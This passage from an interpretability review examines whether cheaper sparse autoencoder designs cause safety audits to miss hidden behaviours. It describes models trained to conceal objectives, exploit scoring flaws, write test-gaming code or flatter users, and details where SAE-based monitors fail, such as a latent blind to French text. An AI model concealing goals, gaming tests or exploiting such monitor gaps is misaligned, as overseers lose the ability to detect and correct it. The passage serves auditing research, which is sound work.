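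*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) describes a training method that carries the output's influence backward through the whole model. The method first trains a small network at each layer to predict the next layer's activation from 64 active latents. It then lowers the limit to 32 and retrains the networks one by one, starting from the last layer. The last network is trained to match the model's output distribution, and each earlier one to produce an activation that the next layer's encoder turns into the same latents as the real activation. On eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters, latents in neighboring layers corresponded more closely than with other methods. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs and less than half as long as for end-to-end ones.

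Such latents should make it easier to follow a feature from layer to layer. But Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with what they trained for, and they treat their steering and ablation tests as the main independent evidence. The objective also doesn't directly reward keeping a feature that doesn't help predict the next layer's active latents. A feature could drop out if the model computes and overwrites it within one layer, or if its latent at the next layer isn't among the top 32. Kaneko and colleagues concede that a feature discarded under the tighter limit isn't necessarily irrelevant to the output.

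All of these methods still weight by frequency, because the KL loss is an average over tokens. They also don't add examples of rare features. In the second stage of Kaneko and colleagues' method, each pair of neighboring layers in GPT-2 Large gets about 28 million tokens, in which the trigger phrase would appear about three times.

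## Have safety audits missed anything because of these shortcuts?

An SAE can lose an important feature while its scores barely change, but that doesn't show that any audit has missed something as a result. To attribute a miss to a shortcut, someone would have to repeat the audit with an SAE built without the shortcut and find what the first audit missed. Without that comparison, the cause could just as well be the auditor, the prompts or a weakness that SAEs have even without the shortcut. Most of the published evidence concerns these other causes.

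### What auditors have found with SAEs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger set of such models.

SAEs at first seemed to be the best method for part of this work. But Sam Marks, one of the researchers, later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline. Marks took this mostly as a sign that understanding a model's training data without looking inside the model is easier than the team had realized. The audit therefore shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that they need an SAE to do it.

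Anthropic has since used SAEs to assess its new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried SAE latents alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Der and colleagues report that Anthropic compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents included "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors picked out the important ones using gradient attribution, a quick estimate of how much each latent affects the output.

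The audit took the most common shortcut, which is to leave layers out. Its SAE has no latent for a feature that first appears in the last third of the model, or for one that the model overwrites before the SAE's layer. In the database search described in the same card, no concerning latents fired until the forbidden answer had appeared. The result would have been the same if Claude had represented an intention to find the answer only at some other layer.

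Anthropic also trained the SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the finetuning that follows pretraining, so auditors were using a borrowed SAE whenever they applied it to a different snapshot. The changes between snapshots are probably small, and OpenAI found its persona latent with an SAE borrowed across a much larger change. But that latent represented something that existed before the finetuning.

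### Models with planted behaviors

Researchers can measure how much an audit missed only if they already know what was there. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. One version flatters its users, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by finetuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models in total.

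The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess described the planted behavior. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the audited model. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools, which had the audited model continue raw text without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAE latents gave little benefit on any type of model.

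SAEs did help with one version of the model that is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to keep asking about AI policy until the bias showed. Even here, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompting tools in 15.

In another case, the agent failed even though the SAE had a relevant latent, so a better dictionary would not have prevented the miss. The planted behavior was to write code that merely returns the expected answers to known tests. A latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" fired, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, in which a tool can produce good evidence that the agent fails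 to turn into the right hypothesis.

Filtering the latents before the agent saw them could also have hidden something. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest latents at each token. It then dropped latents about syntax and discarded every token whose remaining latents didn't share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues needed these steps because the raw output was too long and noisy. But a latent for an unusual feature might rank below the top 50, or it might be discarded with its token because the other latents there were about different subjects.

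General prompts may also never trigger the feature. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped find it. If no prompt comes from an Anthropic researcher, even a perfect dictionary may not reveal the behavior.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the SAE for the original Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues applied it unchanged to the finetuned models, at layer 50 only. Their audits therefore combined two shortcuts, reusing another model's SAE and covering only one layer, so the results shouldn't be counted as failures of SAEs used without these shortcuts. When the agent failed, the cause may have been either shortcut, the filtering, the prompts or the agent itself, and the success rates don't show which.

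Der and colleagues give a small example of the same ambiguity. They asked a Qwen model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. In the SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole turn, the strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An auditor reading only the strongest latents of the ordinary SAE couldn't tell whether that SAE lacked a latent for wrong answers or had one further down the list.

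### Failures of full-cost SAEs

Cleaner evidence comes from tests in which the researcher chooses a concept and tries to detect it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when those prompts differ from the training examples. Linear probes on the original activations did better. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research.

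*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks ranging from recognizing basketball players' names to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The comparison used SAEs from the first Gemma Scope suite, with up to a million latents, on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Google trained these SAEs separately for each layer, so sharing a dictionary across layers cannot explain a failure here.

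One study tested whether adding SAE latents as a sixth option alongside five ordinary classification methods would improve results. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new data. They chose the SAE method for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having it available slightly lowered the average score. It also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or mostly of one class. When some training labels were wrong, a classifier built on SAE latents did worse than one built on the activations.

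One of their failures would matter to anyone using a latent as a monitor. A latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at recognizing English sentences that contain the phrase, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations it scored only 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its label doesn't specify a language. If the latent were for a dangerous request, an auditor who had tested it only in English would trust a monitor that didn't work in French.

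In another case, the latent worked but its label was wrong. The best latent for recognizing Italian subjects scored 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would miss it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also partly tested one shortcut by comparing dictionaries of different widths. Averaged over the tasks, width made little difference to how well the latents classified text, while a higher L0 helped. This supports using narrow dictionaries, but only for fairly common concepts. Emotions, languages and sports come up often enough in ordinary text that even the narrowest of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, should represent them in some form.

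Newer SAE designs were at most slightly better than older ones at these tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, notes that reconstruction had improved between the older and newer designs and suggests that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Was this a fair test?

Marks argued that these experiments are weak evidence about whether SAEs miss features. Even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier, because a linear probe with good training examples is already close to ideal. According to Marks, the experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, which could be false even if the SAE had found every concept in the model.

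Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because a good SAE should have come close. A large gap suggests either that the model has no single concept of harmful intent or that the SAE failed to find it. Nanda added that the team changed its priorities because of several failed applications and known defects such as missing features and low sensitivity, not because of this experiment alone.

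Another reader suggested an explanation that fits both views. The model might represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it, and the SAE might have captured the model's version correctly. The SAE would then do worse on the benchmark but be more useful for predicting the model's behavior. The reader suggested testing SAEs on such predictions instead, such as whether the model will refuse a prompt. This would be a better test for audits, since auditors want to know how the model classifies a request.

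Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should be used for discovery. When researchers ask what makes people click on a headline, for example, the answer may be an ordinary idea such as surprise, but nobody knew that beforehand. They find that many of the positive results for SAEs come from tasks like this, while the negative ones come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept.

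Auditing for hidden behavior is a discovery task, so *AuditBench* tests this argument. The agent did not know which behavior it was looking for, and SAEs still gave little benefit overall. The regulation case went as Peng and colleagues would predict, because the latents supplied an idea that the agent rarely had on its own, but other tools supplied it more often. The SAE was borrowed and the agent was weak, so these results don't refute the case for using SAEs in discovery, but they show that nobody should take it for granted.

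Marks also sees a use for SAEs when people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what it thinks the human believes. If the two agree on every question that humans can check, no labeled data can distinguish them. If an SAE has separate latents for the two mechanisms, someone could still remove the unwanted one. Marks guesses that only about 35% of the value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of it lies in cases like this.

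The evidence for this use is still thin. Its main demonstration was removing gender from a classifier of professors and nurses, and Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words also works well there. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. If Marks is right, however, merged latents are a more serious problem than Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest, because a narrow dictionary that puts both mechanisms in one latent could still classify answers well, but nobody could use it to remove one mechanism and keep the other.

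### Measuring what is missing

Audits and classification tasks reveal a missing feature only indirectly. Three other kinds of test are more direct, but each leaves out something an auditor needs.

The first uses synthetic data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAEs recovered under a tenth of the features in such data. They checked each true feature and counted it as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so a feature with no matching latent counted as a miss.

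Some other scores don't count such misses. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the most similar true feature and measure how well the latent detects it. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes, which learn from labeled examples, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So SAE latents are imperfect detectors even when every feature is a linear direction, as SAEs assume. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own, but they don't lower the SAEs' score because it is averaged over latents. A narrower dictionary could score higher if its latents detected their matched features better.

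The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can be a very misleading measure of latent quality. The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time based on what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the highest explained variance and some of the worst latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the SAE's explained variance rose while its latents matched the true features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

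Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. In one version, they started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at or above 0.8. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary ones.

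| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these latents could still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But at one of the settings they tested, a single latent still classified as well as one from an ordinary SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some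 will match almost any common concept by chance.

This result matters most for transferred initialization. When an SAE starts from a neighboring layer's weights, its latents can stay within the same distance of their starting points. Those weights are far better than random ones, so the SAE's scores should be at least as hard to tell apart from those of an SAE trained from scratch. Good scores are therefore not evidence that it has learned what is new in its own layer.

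The third kind of test looks for cases where a latent should fire but doesn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 passages on which a latent fires and have a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They give the model the passages without a label for the latent, because an inaccurate label would make the latent seem less sensitive than it is.

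To check the method, the researchers mixed real examples with new passages on which a latent had failed to fire, and asked people how similar each one was to the latent's other examples. The raters called 79% of the new passages indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the real ones, so most of these failures were genuine.

In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had labels that predicted very well where they fired. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth.

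Smaller dictionaries need less compute and do better on one measure, sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, and it persisted when they compared latents that fire equally often. Absorption probably explains part of it. Higher L0 raised sensitivity, and it also reduced missed cases in *SynthSAEBench* and improved classification for Kantamneni and colleagues. A narrower dictionary with a higher L0 may therefore work better for a monitor than a wide, very sparse one, provided the narrower one has a latent for the concept.

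A high sensitivity score doesn't mean that a latent covers its whole concept. The living-room latent fires only on English text, so all its examples would be in English, and the new passages would almost certainly be too. It could score 100% even though it doesn't fire on French text. The test finds gaps among cases that resemble the examples, but it misses whole categories where the latent never fires.

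The test also leaves out rare features. Tian and colleagues needed at least 15 examples of each latent firing in 2 million tokens, or about one in every 133,000. The trigger phrase from earlier, which appears once in 10 million tokens, is 75 times too rare. This filter and a second one, which removed latents that need a longer context, excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

### The audit that would settle it

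None of these tests measured whether auditors find fewer hidden behaviors when they use an SAE built with these shortcuts. Sheshadri and colleagues compared SAEs with other tools, not with other SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE widths on concepts they already knew. Researchers could test this directly by planting known behaviors in a model and running the same audit several times, changing only the SAE.

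The researchers would have to control how often each behavior's trigger appears in the text used to train the SAEs, because every dictionary will have a latent for a very common trigger and none will have one for an extremely rare trigger. Under Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary with 32,768 live latents has even odds of having a latent for a trigger that appears about once in 33,000 tokens. With 131,072 live latents, the odds are even at about once in 131,000 tokens. The two widths should therefore differ most for triggers between those frequencies, or somewhat beyond them.

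Next, the researchers would locate each behavior's feature in the model without using any SAE. They know the trigger, so they can train a linear probe at every layer to see where the model distinguishes triggering text from ordinary text. A probe shows only that the information is present, so to check that the model uses it, they can copy the activation at one layer from a run with the trigger into a run without it and see whether the behavior appears. Some features will persist through many layers, and others will last only one or two. If sharing a dictionary creates blind spots, they should appear mainly among the short-lived features.

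The SAEs should use the same text, sparsity rule and L0, so that only the shortcut differs. Two additional dictionaries would show how well auditors can do at best and at worst. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does the same for scores, using a perfect SAE built from the true features and several SAEs with random or shuffled weights.

| Dictionary | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each layer, trained from scratch | The standard for comparison |
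| One SAE for each group of neighboring layers | Sharing |
| SAEs started from a neighboring layer's weights and trained briefly | Transferred initialization |
| A separate SAE for each layer, with a quarter of the latents | Narrowing |
| The full-cost SAEs plus a handmade latent for each planted feature | How often auditors succeed when the latent certainly exists |
| SAEs with frozen random directions | How often they succeed by luck or by chatting |

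The dictionary with handmade latents matters because of the tool-to-agent gap. If auditors find only 60% of the behaviors even with a latent made for each one, they are missing the other 40% because of the audit method, and no improvement to the SAEs will recover them.

Comparing SAEs trained with and without sharing takes several training runs of each kind, with different random starting weights. Two SAEs trained without sharing on the same layer can have fewer than half of their latents in common, so a difference between single runs might only reflect their starting weights. Suppose a latent for a planted feature appears in 7 of 10 runs without sharing and 4 of 10 runs with it. Even if sharing had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

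The auditors shouldn't know which dictionary they have. One language model should write all the labels in the same way, and the researchers should renumber the latents, because a latent number like 120,000 reveals the dictionary's width. This is much easier with AI agents than with people, since a new run starts with no memory of the previous one.

The main result would be the detection rate, meaning the share of audits that identify the planted behavior. To reliably distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 40%, the researchers would need about 385 independent audits for each kind of dictionary. An experiment on the scale of *AuditBench*, with 896 runs per tool, may still be too small because it would cover only 14 behaviors, and runs on the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together. Adding behaviors would help more than adding runs.

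Part of this experiment could already be run without training any new SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 includes a narrow and a wide SAE for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with the same L0 targets. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data, their agent and the pipeline for planting behaviors. Someone could plant the behaviors in a Gemma 3 chat model and run the same audits with both widths. Both SAEs would come from the unmodified model, so this would compare widths fairly but would not test the effects of transfer or sharing.

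For each miss, the researchers should also check whether any latent in the dictionary responds to the trigger. In a clear case of a blind spot caused by a shortcut, auditors would usually find the behavior with the separate SAEs but rarely with the shared ones. The probes would show that the behavior's feature exists at only one layer of a group, and across several training runs, most of the separate SAEs but almost none of the shared ones would have a latent for it.
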